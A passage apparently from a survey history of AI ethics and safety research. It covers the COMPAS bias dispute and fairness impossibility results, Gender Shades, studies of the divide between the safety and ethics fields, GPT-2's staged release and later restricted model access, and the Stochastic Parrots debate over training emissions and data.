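A Black defendant who did not reoffend was thus almost twice as likely as a white one to get a score that could keep him in jail. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black defendants who did to have been rated low-risk. When the reporters adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and later offending, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. COMPAS was also not very accurate for anyone. Given two random defendants, it ranked their risk correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

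Northpointe replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups, because similar proportions of the Black and white defendants it labelled high-risk went on to reoffend. ProPublica's own counts roughly agree, as the last row of the table shows. Both parties were right, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes. They used different measures, which cannot both be equal across groups when the groups have different base rates (the share of people who reoffend).

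An invented example with two groups of 100 people shows how this happens.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| People labelled high-risk | 50 | 30 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 30 | 18 |
| High-risk people who do not | 20 | 12 |
| Share of high-risk labels that prove right | 30/50 = 60% | 18/30 = 60% |
| Share of reoffenders labelled high-risk | 30/50 = 60% | 18/30 = 60% |
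| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 12/70 = 17% |

A high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, yet a harmless person in Group A is more than twice as likely to get one, because Group A has more mistaken labels and fewer harmless people. The county could raise Group B's false positive rate to 40% by labelling another 16 of its harmless people high-risk. But then only 18 of the 46 labels in Group B, or 39%, would be correct, and a judge would have to interpret the same label differently for each group.

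Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict is unavoidable. Let *p* be the base rate, *PPV* the share of high-risk labels that prove right, *FPR* the false positive rate and *FNR* the false negative rate. Then

*FPR* = [ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] × [ (1 − *PPV*) / *PPV* ] × (1 − *FNR*)

If two groups have the same *PPV* but different base rates, they cannot also have the same *FPR* and *FNR*, unless the program never makes a mistake. Two other teams reached similar results at about the same time. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had the same *PPV* (61%) and *FNR* (37%) for both groups, the formula would give false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. The difference in base rates alone could therefore produce most of the gap that ProPublica found.

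The formula does not determine which kind of equality a court should choose. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept and examines how unequal errors affect people. Suppose judges sentenced everyone with a low score to six months and everyone else to twelve. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would then serve an average of (12 − 6) × (0.449 − 0.235), or about 1.3 months, longer than white defendants. If a high score brought extra support instead of a longer sentence, the same errors would matter much less.

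*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that false positive rates are a misleading measure of fairness because they depend on how risk is spread within each group. A county could even equalise them by making its predictions less accurate. In one calculation, the rates became equal once the scores for Black defendants were barely better than random, so the county would have chosen which Black defendants to detain largely by chance. This is a good reason not to make equal false positive rates the only goal, but it does not help the harmless people whom the existing scores kept in jail.

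Both arguments rely on flawed reoffending figures. Reoffending here means a new arrest, so if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates already contain that bias. ProPublica quotes an earlier study suggesting that bias in the justice system "may distort the measurement of 'true' recidivism". ProPublica also mistakenly kept some reoffenders whom it had followed for less than two years while dropping comparable people who had not reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this error, which lowers the share of defendants who reoffended from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes the share of labels that prove right, which was Northpointe's measure, but has little effect on the false positive rates. Scholars still argue about the base rates, which *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) lists as one of two main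 statistical complaints about attempts to show bias in COMPAS.

### Crawford and Calo's "blind spot"

In October 2016 *Nature* published *There is a blind spot in AI research* by Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and Ryan Calo, a law professor who had given one of the four opening talks in San Juan. The two had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI's social effects that summer. They used ProPublica's finding in a broader argument that fears about future machines were distracting researchers from the risks of existing ones. Hospitals, banks, employers and courts were already using AI systems, but there was no agreed method for measuring how these systems affected people over time.

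Crawford and Calo find three common responses to such worries insufficient. Companies fix faults after people complain. Designers ask future users about their values, but usually assume that the system will be built. Commentators discuss thought experiments, such as a superintelligent machine that destroys humanity or a driverless car that must choose whom to kill. The driverless-car puzzle does not help with larger questions, such as whether a city should spend its money on public transport instead.

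They propose a fourth approach, "social-systems analysis", which would trace a system's effects on everyone involved, from its conception to its regulation. One of their examples is a program that the Chicago police used to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that the program made these people more likely to become police targets but did not reduce crime. Another example is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so its records rarely showed them needing further care.

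Amodei and colleagues might have classed the pneumonia model as a case of faulty training data, close to the problem they called distributional shift. The two approaches overlap here, but Crawford and Calo add that a researcher has to know the hospital's rules, and perhaps its insurance arrangements, to understand why the data are misleading.

In 2016, critics argued that concern about superintelligence had led researchers to neglect deployed systems. Their evidence of the neglect is stronger than their evidence of its cause. They give no figures for money or time diverted to superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute's grants were too small to divert much. They are more convincing about public attention, since Bostrom's scenario was famous and few people had heard of COMPAS before May 2016. Critics revived the argument in 2023, and researchers have since tested it.

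Crawford and Calo also complained that people had no power to question the decisions AI systems made about them. This is still a problem for anyone who suspects bias. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, reports that a job applicant alleges Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. ProPublica could compare thousands of defendants because their scores were public records. A rejected applicant normally sees only his own rejections, and has to go to court to learn how the software treated others.

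### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three commercial programs without the makers' help. The programs guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly light-skinned faces, so they assembled 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces using dermatologists' six-point scale of skin types and counted the three darkest types as "darker". The programs had the following error rates.

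| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

A program that chose between the two possible answers at random would be wrong half the time. A single accuracy figure would have hidden the problem. Microsoft's program was right about 94% of the time overall, but darker-skinned women, who were about a fifth of the people in the portraits, accounted for roughly 70% of its errors. Separating the results by skin tone or sex alone would also have understated the problem, because the results were worst for darker-skinned women.

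The finding in "Gender Shades" was harder to dispute than ProPublica's because a program can become more accurate for darker-skinned women without becoming less accurate for anyone else. The conflict Chouldechova identified between measures of fairness therefore does not arise. The finding was also narrower, since guessing someone's sex from an official portrait is a different task from matching a blurred face to a police database, and the error rates for one do not apply to the other.

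When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had already released better versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women 18 to 30 percentage points lower. Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, had an error rate of about 31% for the same group. This suggests that publicity improved the products named in the first study but not those of competitors. Gebru later became a leading critic of large language models.

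*Gender Shades* appeared in 2018 at a new conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, now called FAccT. A second conference, on AI, ethics and society (AIES), began the same year. The two conferences gave AI ethics its own places to publish, just as AI safety had its own forums and donors.

### How far the two fields separated

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate the two fields are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, including FAccT and AIES, for the years 2020 to 2025. They then listed 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". If a paper matched at least one term, a language model judged whether safety or ethics was its main subject, which left 6,442 papers.

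Each paper's score was the share of its matched terms that came from the safety list rather than the ethics list. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scored 0.75 and counted as mixed. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and only 609 mixed.

According to Roytburg and Miller, the yearly total rose from 510 papers in 2020 to 667 in 2021, 938 in 2022, 1,181 in 2023 and 1,871 in 2024. (The 2025 total was 1,275, but two of the largest conferences had not yet published their proceedings.) AI conferences also grew in these years, so the totals do not show whether either subject took up a larger share of the field.

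Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection stay within one group. They describe these as collaborations between people who work only on safety or only on ethics, but that does not fit their own definitions. More than half of these authors had a mixed record. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never have written a paper together, because it would have to match terms from only the safety list and also from only the ethics list. The remaining 16.9% must therefore involve mixed authors. The published percentages are consistent with assigning each mixed author to one side, perhaps according to which subject dominated their work. If so, the figure means that people who lean towards one subject mostly write with others who lean the same way.

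The method also produces some of this agreement. Authors get their labels from their papers, so two people who write a paper together receive part of the same label. Roytburg and Miller's figure was significantly higher than the one they got after shuffling the labels among authors at random. But shuffling also removes the agreement that comes from shared papers, so the comparison cannot show how much of the 83.1% is due to the method.

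Their abstract also attributes more than 85% of the links between the groups to 5% of papers, but the underlying table counts authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. Almost any two groups would show the same apparent fragility, because a few people have so many co-authors that they would connect them. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the share was still 86.4%.

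Chains of five steps or fewer connect only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, modestly below the 21.5% found when the labels are random. Such chains connect even fewer pairs of ethics researchers, 15.0%, so part of the distance between the two fields arises because ethics research is itself loosely connected.

Sorting papers by keyword also has problems. The safety list includes "jailbreaking", which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and the ethics list includes "deepfakes", though both terms concern misuse. "Explainability" is on the safety list, although ethics researchers also demand explanations of automated decisions. In a trial on papers whose subject was already known, the safety terms wrongly picked out 41% of irrelevant papers and the ethics terms 56%. The language model was meant to remove such mistakes, but the division into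 safety and ethics still depended on the two lists.

Co-authorship also doesn't show whom researchers read, cite or argue with. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this, and that they left out journals, company reports and preprints, where a good deal of safety research appears. Their study is decent evidence that the two groups seldom write papers together, but it only weakly supports the claim that they ignore each other's ideas.

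Roytburg and Miller trace the separation partly to two complaints. Ethics researchers make the distraction argument. Safety researchers and engineers reply that demands such as "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a model, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. The ProPublica case supports each side a little. The reporters turned a demand for justice into a number anyone could check, but Chouldechova then proved that no program could satisfy every reasonable version of that demand.

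### Problems that both fields study

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the content of the two fields instead of their authors. They took 1,770 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES, and 1,780 safety papers from their earlier review of AI safety research and the websites of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. This sample includes many of the reports and preprints that Roytburg and Miller left out. One of the two read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three remedies.

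Most ethics papers dealt with discrimination and unfair treatment, while the safety papers most often dealt with badly specified systems. Each field also neglected some of the other's methods. Safety researchers almost never asked affected people to take part in design, and ethics researchers did not study how to monitor a language model's written reasoning. Several problems appeared in both collections, though researchers in the two fields often asked different questions about them.

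| Shared problem | What ethics researchers tend to ask | What safety researchers tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can explain a model's output | Can a person who is refused a loan get an explanation she can act on? | Can engineers see inside the model well enough to monitor and control it? |
| Tests of models are unreliable | Do the tests reveal unfair results? | Do the tests reveal dangerous or uncontrollable abilities? |
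| Conditions change after training | Is a fair model still fair for a new population? | Does a reliable model start to fail? |
| The origin of training data is unclear | Did the developer use private, copyrighted or abusive material? | Has the model memorised its data or learned something general? |
| Rules for AI are weak | Who is liable when a system does harm? | Who makes sure that a system stays reliable throughout its use? |

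The pneumonia model would fit several rows of this table. A team from one field could use the other's tools on such problems. Roytburg and Miller suggest, for example, that methods for looking inside neural networks could help auditors find the source of a bias.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the language of the two fields has become more alike, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools may have made all scientific prose more uniform, so the trend may not mean that the fields' ideas have converged. Their labels depend on one reader's judgement of abstracts, and papers that address the same problem may still propose different answers. They recommend that researchers look for common problems and state their disagreements openly, but accept that confrontation may work better where a compromise would weaken the rules on AI.

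A survey suggests that working habits and money keep the fields apart as much as beliefs do. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them. Seventy-seven of the 93 identified with more than one area of research, though they were choosing among technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative work, not between safety and ethics. Technical researchers collaborated least with other disciplines and placed less value on studies of human subjects than sociotechnical researchers did. Cost may also discourage such studies. One interviewee had planned an experiment with people that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000.

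Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two fields together. Their sample therefore probably over-represents people who want to cooperate, but some of them were still disappointed. One interviewee said the attempts to connect the fields at the 2026 meeting "didn't quite work this year". Another, who works on governance, thought the conference still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

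## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but declined to publish the full version. People from both fields were involved in the decision. Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the announcement, and Ryan Calo, who had co-written the "blind spot" article, commented on a draft. OpenAI feared that people would deliberately misuse the model, a kind of harm that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had excluded from its definition of accidents. AI researchers normally put their code and trained models online with their papers so that others can check the work and build on it. OpenAI's refusal started an argument about whether researchers should continue to do so.

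### What GPT-2 could write

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from eight million web pages, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company chose pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and given at least three points, a rough sign that somebody had found them worth reading. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 25 times as many as the 2012 ImageNet network.

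When a user types an opening, GPT-2 gives every possible next word a probability. The program then picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI's best-known sample began with two invented sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued with a news story in which the unicorns have four horns and Dr Jorge Pérez, a biologist from the University of La Paz, comes across a valley with a natural fountain. Nobody had programmed in the fact that a biologist working in the Andes might have such a name and employer.

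OpenAI selected its samples by hand and admitted that it usually took a few tries to get a good one. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or the singer Miley Cyrus. The model often did badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. It scored 70.7% on a set of test sentences like Selman's about the ball and the Styrofoam table, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier program and more than 92% for people.

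### Why OpenAI held it back

OpenAI listed four misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). People were already doing all of these, but a language model could make them much cheaper.

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews, describes how OpenAI reached its decision. A senior member of the company, whom he calls Cameron, remembered sitting in an airport in the winter of 2018–19, generating fake news about Theresa May on a laptop and being shocked at how good it had become. Some people had already told him not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. In a report on the malicious use of AI that year, academics and OpenAI staff had asked whether researchers should sometimes delay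 publication for security reasons, and GPT-2 gave OpenAI a chance to try this.

OpenAI had other motives besides fear of misuse. Cameron told Shevlane that withholding the model was "a symbolic thing", a way of doing something other than the default. In January 2019 Google researchers had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting applications of a similar model. OpenAI's staff expected other laboratories to publicise such models without any warning, and they wanted to frame the subject first. In public they called the decision an experiment and wrote that they were not sure it was right.

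### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI initially published only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2 and promised to discuss its policy again in six months. In May it announced a staged release of the larger versions.

| Release (2019) | Parameters | Misuse that concerned OpenAI | Why OpenAI went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Fake news, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, spam and phishing | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model. |
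| May | 355 million | The same misuses, with a risk higher than for the small model but substantially lower than for the full one | Many groups could already train a model this good. |
| August | 774 million | Disinformation that readers believe, and use by terrorists and extremists | OpenAI had found useful applications and no malicious ones. |
| November | 1.5 billion | Propaganda from versions retrained by extremists, and text that detectors miss | Readers found the text only slightly more credible than the previous version's. |

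(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so both sets of figures are in circulation.)

Shevlane sees the plan as an attempt to escape the Collingridge dilemma, in which people learn what a technology does to society only after it has spread too widely to control. A staged release is meant to slow that spread and help people learn the effects sooner. OpenAI therefore shared the larger versions with four university groups under a legal agreement and had its own staff look for misuse.

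### The evidence gathered between releases

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the samples from the model's output, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects what a person and the model can do together. In a later comparison of model sizes, people rated the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

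The last increase was so small that it made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Comparing a model with the previous version is a sensible way to estimate the extra harm from one release. But if every version is only slightly more convincing than the last, the same reasoning would justify every release, however convincing the text eventually became.

OpenAI also trained a second neural network to tell GPT-2's text from ordinary web pages. It detected about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low for a detector to work alone. In August the company had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose a website receives a million posts, a model wrote 1% of them, and the detector is 95% accurate on both kinds. It would correctly flag 9,500 posts written by the model, but it would also wrongly flag 49,500 written by people.

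| Accuracy | Machine-written posts flagged | Human posts flagged by mistake | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

At 95% accuracy, five out of six accusations would be false, because human posts far outnumber machine-written ones. A forger can also make detection harder by changing how the program picks words. Picking only from the most likely words makes text unnaturally predictable, which a detector can learn to notice, but other methods leave fewer traces. Training GPT-2 further on a particular kind of text also lowered the detectors' accuracy.

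Researchers on extremism at the Middlebury Institute used such further training to make GPT-2 produce white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist propaganda. This showed that extremists could misuse the model, but OpenAI found no sign that they had. The company saw people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found no code, instructions or actual cases. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release by Irene Solaiman and colleagues, cites "minimal evidence of misuse".

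That finding is weak evidence about the full model, which OpenAI had not yet released. Copies of similar quality had been online for less than three months. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and a competent propagandist would have had good reason to hide any misuse.

The tests for bias were the least developed. OpenAI probed the model for some gender, racial and religious biases and used the findings in a "model card", a document that tells users about a model's known problems. It said the probes were not comprehensive, and researchers at the University of Oregon were working on others. In February OpenAI had given biased language as one of its reasons for withholding the model, but in its August and November announcements it cited no result on bias as a reason for or against release.

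### Publicity, open science and copying

Many researchers were hostile to the decision from the start. Some called it a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). OpenAI had briefed journalists before other scientists could examine the work, and it was raising money from investors that year. Shevlane points out that this suspicion was hard to avoid, because a laboratory that calls its model new and dangerous is also claiming credit for an advance.

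One critic mocked the alarm by noting that GPT-2 had improved the record on a standard test by only 0.8. The test measures perplexity, which is

perplexity = exp( − average of ln *p* )

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/18 would have a perplexity of 18, as if it were guessing among 18 equally likely words. GPT-2 lowered the record from 18.3 to 17.5 on the test in question. But this was the smallest improvement among the four perplexity results OpenAI published, and on another test the figure fell from 39.1 to 18.3. Perplexity also does not directly measure whether a whole page makes sense, which was what had alarmed OpenAI's staff. Shevlane's interviews suggest that their alarm was sincere, though the interviewees were defending their own decision.

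Other researchers objected that secrecy would hold back people trying to build defences. Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington wanted to study how to detect machine-written news, but OpenAI offered his group only limited access to one of the smaller versions. His team therefore built its own model, Grover, in about two months to write fake news. Readers trusted Grover's propaganda more than propaganda written by people. An adapted version was also good at recognising Grover's articles, and Zellers concluded that defenders needed access to the strongest models. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the research and teaching group fast.ai, also argued for release, though its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have published.

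Shevlane asked Zellers why it would be safe to publish a generator together with a detector, when nobody would feel safer if a government handed out 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests. Zellers answered that researchers, at least, should have the guns. But a detector protects people only if websites pay to run it and readers heed the result, whereas a forger can use the generator without anyone's cooperation. Shevlane nevertheless agrees that OpenAI gave too few researchers access, and this weakened its plan, since several groups copied GPT-2 partly because they could not get the original.

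The most practical objection to the staged release was that others could copy the model. An assistant professor at New York University predicted that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 in a month or two. It took about six months. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, published a model of about the same size and nearly the same quality. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, most of it on failed variations, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model whose output was easier to control.

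Google's cloud-computing division had supplied free computing to most of these projects, including Grover. Gokaslan attributed this to Google's commercial interests, since papers about large models advertised its chips, which competed with Nvidia's. Google's help therefore undermined OpenAI's plan without anyone having to disagree with OpenAI about the danger.

Several organisations did cooperate. Hugging Face, despite its commitment to open software, held back its largest version until OpenAI released its own. The Israeli company AI21 did the same, although it thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger. Nvidia kept the weights (the trained parameters) of a much larger model private, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity. Shevlane calls the outcome a partial success and estimates that a malicious user had to wait four to seven months for a model comparable to the full GPT-2.

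### Practising for more dangerous models

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, nearly ended the staged release early. In June 2019 he announced that he had rebuilt the full model and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. (His version later turned out to be much weaker than he had thought.) Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called him and described how Russia had used disinformation, but Leahy still meant to publish. Then a researcher from MIRI told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that it was important for AI researchers to get used to letting a colleague take time over a risky release before much more powerful systems arrived. Leahy agreed at once and did not publish his model.

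OpenAI gave the same reply to its critics. Clark told MIT Technology Review that researchers would need many examples from their own field of how to handle high-stakes work, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. Cameron thought it better to change the rules while doing so seemed "a big joke" than to be unprepared in five years. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on its merits, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

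The argument that withholding GPT-2 was practice for handling more dangerous models explains why OpenAI might hold back one that turned out to be fairly harmless. It also makes the decision hard to criticise, since no outcome for GPT-2 could show that the practice was wasted. But the delay meant that researchers went without a useful model for months, and people who think the first warning was a false alarm may ignore the next.

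Shevlane found that the resistance also came from how scientists see their role. Some interviewees thought that knowledge is almost always good for society and that a trained model counts as knowledge. The second claim is doubtful, because a trained model is a file of numbers that anyone can use but its makers cannot interpret. Others said that preventing misuse was a job for governments. One professor remarked that a person can stab someone in the eye with a pen, and denied that even a bomb is inherently better suited to harm. If society alone determines what a technology does, researchers have no reason to withhold their work.

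Before publishing its model, Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, an organisation whose members include companies and charities, and wrote that the process drew on values "from across society". Shevlane learned that the Partnership's staff had provided a list of questions but made no recommendation, and that nobody had consulted the member organisations. Salesforce answered the questions privately and refused to show him the answers.

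Shevlane concludes that a scientific field is poorly suited to withholding a model. Progress comes in small published steps, so most of what someone needs to copy a model is already public, and the people able to copy it are spread across hundreds of separate organisations. A company can at least give its employees orders, and fewer people could copy a more expensive model.

### From withheld models to controlled access

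OpenAI's next large model, GPT-3, took at least ten times as much computing to train. The company kept it on its own servers, and outsiders used it by sending text over the internet and receiving the results. This gave many more researchers access than the four partnerships had, while OpenAI could monitor what they did and cut them off. Someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and keep it indefinitely.

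By 2023 Irene Solaiman had moved from OpenAI to Hugging Face. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) ranks ways of releasing a model from fully closed to fully open, with staged release near the closed end. She finds that restricted access to language models became more common after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies. GPT-2's staged release may have contributed, but keeping a model private also protects it from competitors. Solaiman warns that closed models concentrate power in a few rich companies and make it harder for outsiders to check for harm.

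Staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased version secret. In 2022 Stability AI opened a hosted service for Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and planned to publish the weights afterwards. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman, who notes that substantial research into a system's social effects generally takes weeks, months or even years. The nine months OpenAI took to release GPT-2 gave researchers time for such work, but a leak can end a stage at any time, and nobody can recall the leaked copies.

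In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a far more capable model than GPT-2. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations had been using a preview since April, and that the model's skill at finding security flaws could help attackers as well as defenders. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had considered existing safeguards insufficient for a wider release, but released a version for general use less than three months later.

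Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains how the company did this on 9 June. Both products use the same model. In Fable, safeguards pass questions on some dangerous topics to a weaker model. In Mythos, Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. The safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, but on average they activated in fewer than 5% of sessions.

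On 9 November Anthropic released an improved pair of models in the same way. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that the company keeps data from the use of Fable models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

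OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2, and at each stage almost everybody could download the same model. Anthropic publishes no weights and divides access by topic and by user. This addresses part of Zellers's complaint, since defenders can work with the strongest version while the public uses a restricted one. But Anthropic decides who counts as a defender, and researchers whose legitimate work triggers the safeguards have to ask it for permission.

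## The Stochastic Parrots dispute and the first catalogues of language-model harms

GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Within a year Google described a model with 1.6 trillion. Larger models kept setting records on standard tests, and companies competed to build them. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether a language model could be too big.

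Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, where her co-author Angelina McMillan-Major also worked. Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades*, led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Mitchell is listed on *Stochastic Parrots* as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" because, by her account, Google ordered her to remove her name. *Stochastic Parrots* uses existing research, with no new experiments, to argue against making models bigger for its own sake. A dispute over a draft ended Gebru's time at Google three months before the final version came out.

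### The energy figure and its correction

The paper begins with the carbon emissions and financial cost of computing. It cites a 2019 study in which Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The procedure was a neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs for a network and keeps the best. Strubell's team also estimated that using such a search to improve a translation program by 0.1 points on a standard scale cost about $150,000 in computing.

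Bender and colleagues add that the people who suffer the environmental harm are seldom the people who benefit from the models. Rising seas will probably flood the Maldives by 2100, but nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

The figure of 284 tonnes was much too high. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated the emissions for the computers Google had actually used in the search and got 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Strubell's team had assumed that the search tested every design at full size, but Google's researchers had used a small stand-in task. That misunderstanding made the estimate about 19 times too high, and Google's efficient chips and data centres account for the rest of the difference. The figure was also for a search, whose result developers can reuse, although some newspapers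 reported it as the emissions from training one model.

Patterson and colleagues calculate the energy for training as

energy in kWh = hours × number of chips × average watts per chip × overhead ÷ 1,000

where the overhead covers cooling and other electricity that the building uses. Multiplying by the emissions per kWh of the local supply gives the carbon footprint.

| | Google's design search | GPT-3 |
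|---|---|---|
| Training time | 6.8 days | 14.8 days |
| Chips | 200 | 10,000 |
| Average power per chip | 208 watts | 330 watts |
| Overhead | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Energy | 7,500 kWh | 1,287,000 kWh |
| Emissions | 3.2 tonnes | 552 tonnes |

The paper's example was wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred, but the correction helps Google less than it first appears to, because training GPT-3 emitted almost twice the mistaken figure of 284 tonnes, or about as much as three round trips of a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, co-wrote the recalculation, which came out in April 2021, a month after the paper it corrects. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of the subject, still gave the old figure when it described Strubell's work.

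Patterson and colleagues also cite a reassuring study, published before GPT-3, which found that data centres used only 6% more energy than in 2010 although their computing capacity had grown by 550%. Leading models in 2025 needed more than ten times as many chips as GPT-3. Training also uses less energy than running finished models, which Nvidia estimated to be 80–90% of machine-learning work. Bender and colleagues had warned of this too, and their general claim that energy use would grow has proved much more accurate than their number.

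### Whose words the models learn

In the second part of their argument, Bender and colleagues say that even a very large collection of training text does not represent everybody, because people drop out at each stage. Reddit users had in effect chosen GPT-2's training pages, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a much larger crawl of the web with a program that selected pages resembling GPT-2's, so the tastes of Reddit users shaped that model as well. Google trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter model on a collection whose makers had removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of the words relate to sex, and the rule also removes pages that gay people wrote for one another.

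A model trained only once on such text also keeps the attitudes of that time, even as political movements change how people speak. Bender and colleagues recommend that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

Direct checks of the training text and the models' output are more convincing than the Reddit figures, which describe the people who shared the links rather than those who wrote the pages. Researchers found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data. GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of test cases.

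Those results do not apply to the models of 2026, which developers train further on people's judgements of their answers. This changes what a model writes but does not involve examining the original training text. The recommendation had little effect on the leading companies, which went on to use more text. OpenAI never published GPT-3's training data.

### Fluency, understanding and the roads not taken

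Bender and colleagues distinguished the harm a model does from the research it displaces. About 26% of papers sampled from three major conferences on language technology since 2018 cited BERT, a language model Google released that year. They argued that working to beat tests with larger models took time away from small, carefully chosen datasets, neglected languages and methods that might capture meaning. Nobody can check this claim directly, since the other research did not happen. They also doubted that beating such tests brought anyone closer to general language understanding, but the large models that followed went much further than they expected and could summarise, translate, answer questions and write software without a separate design for each task.

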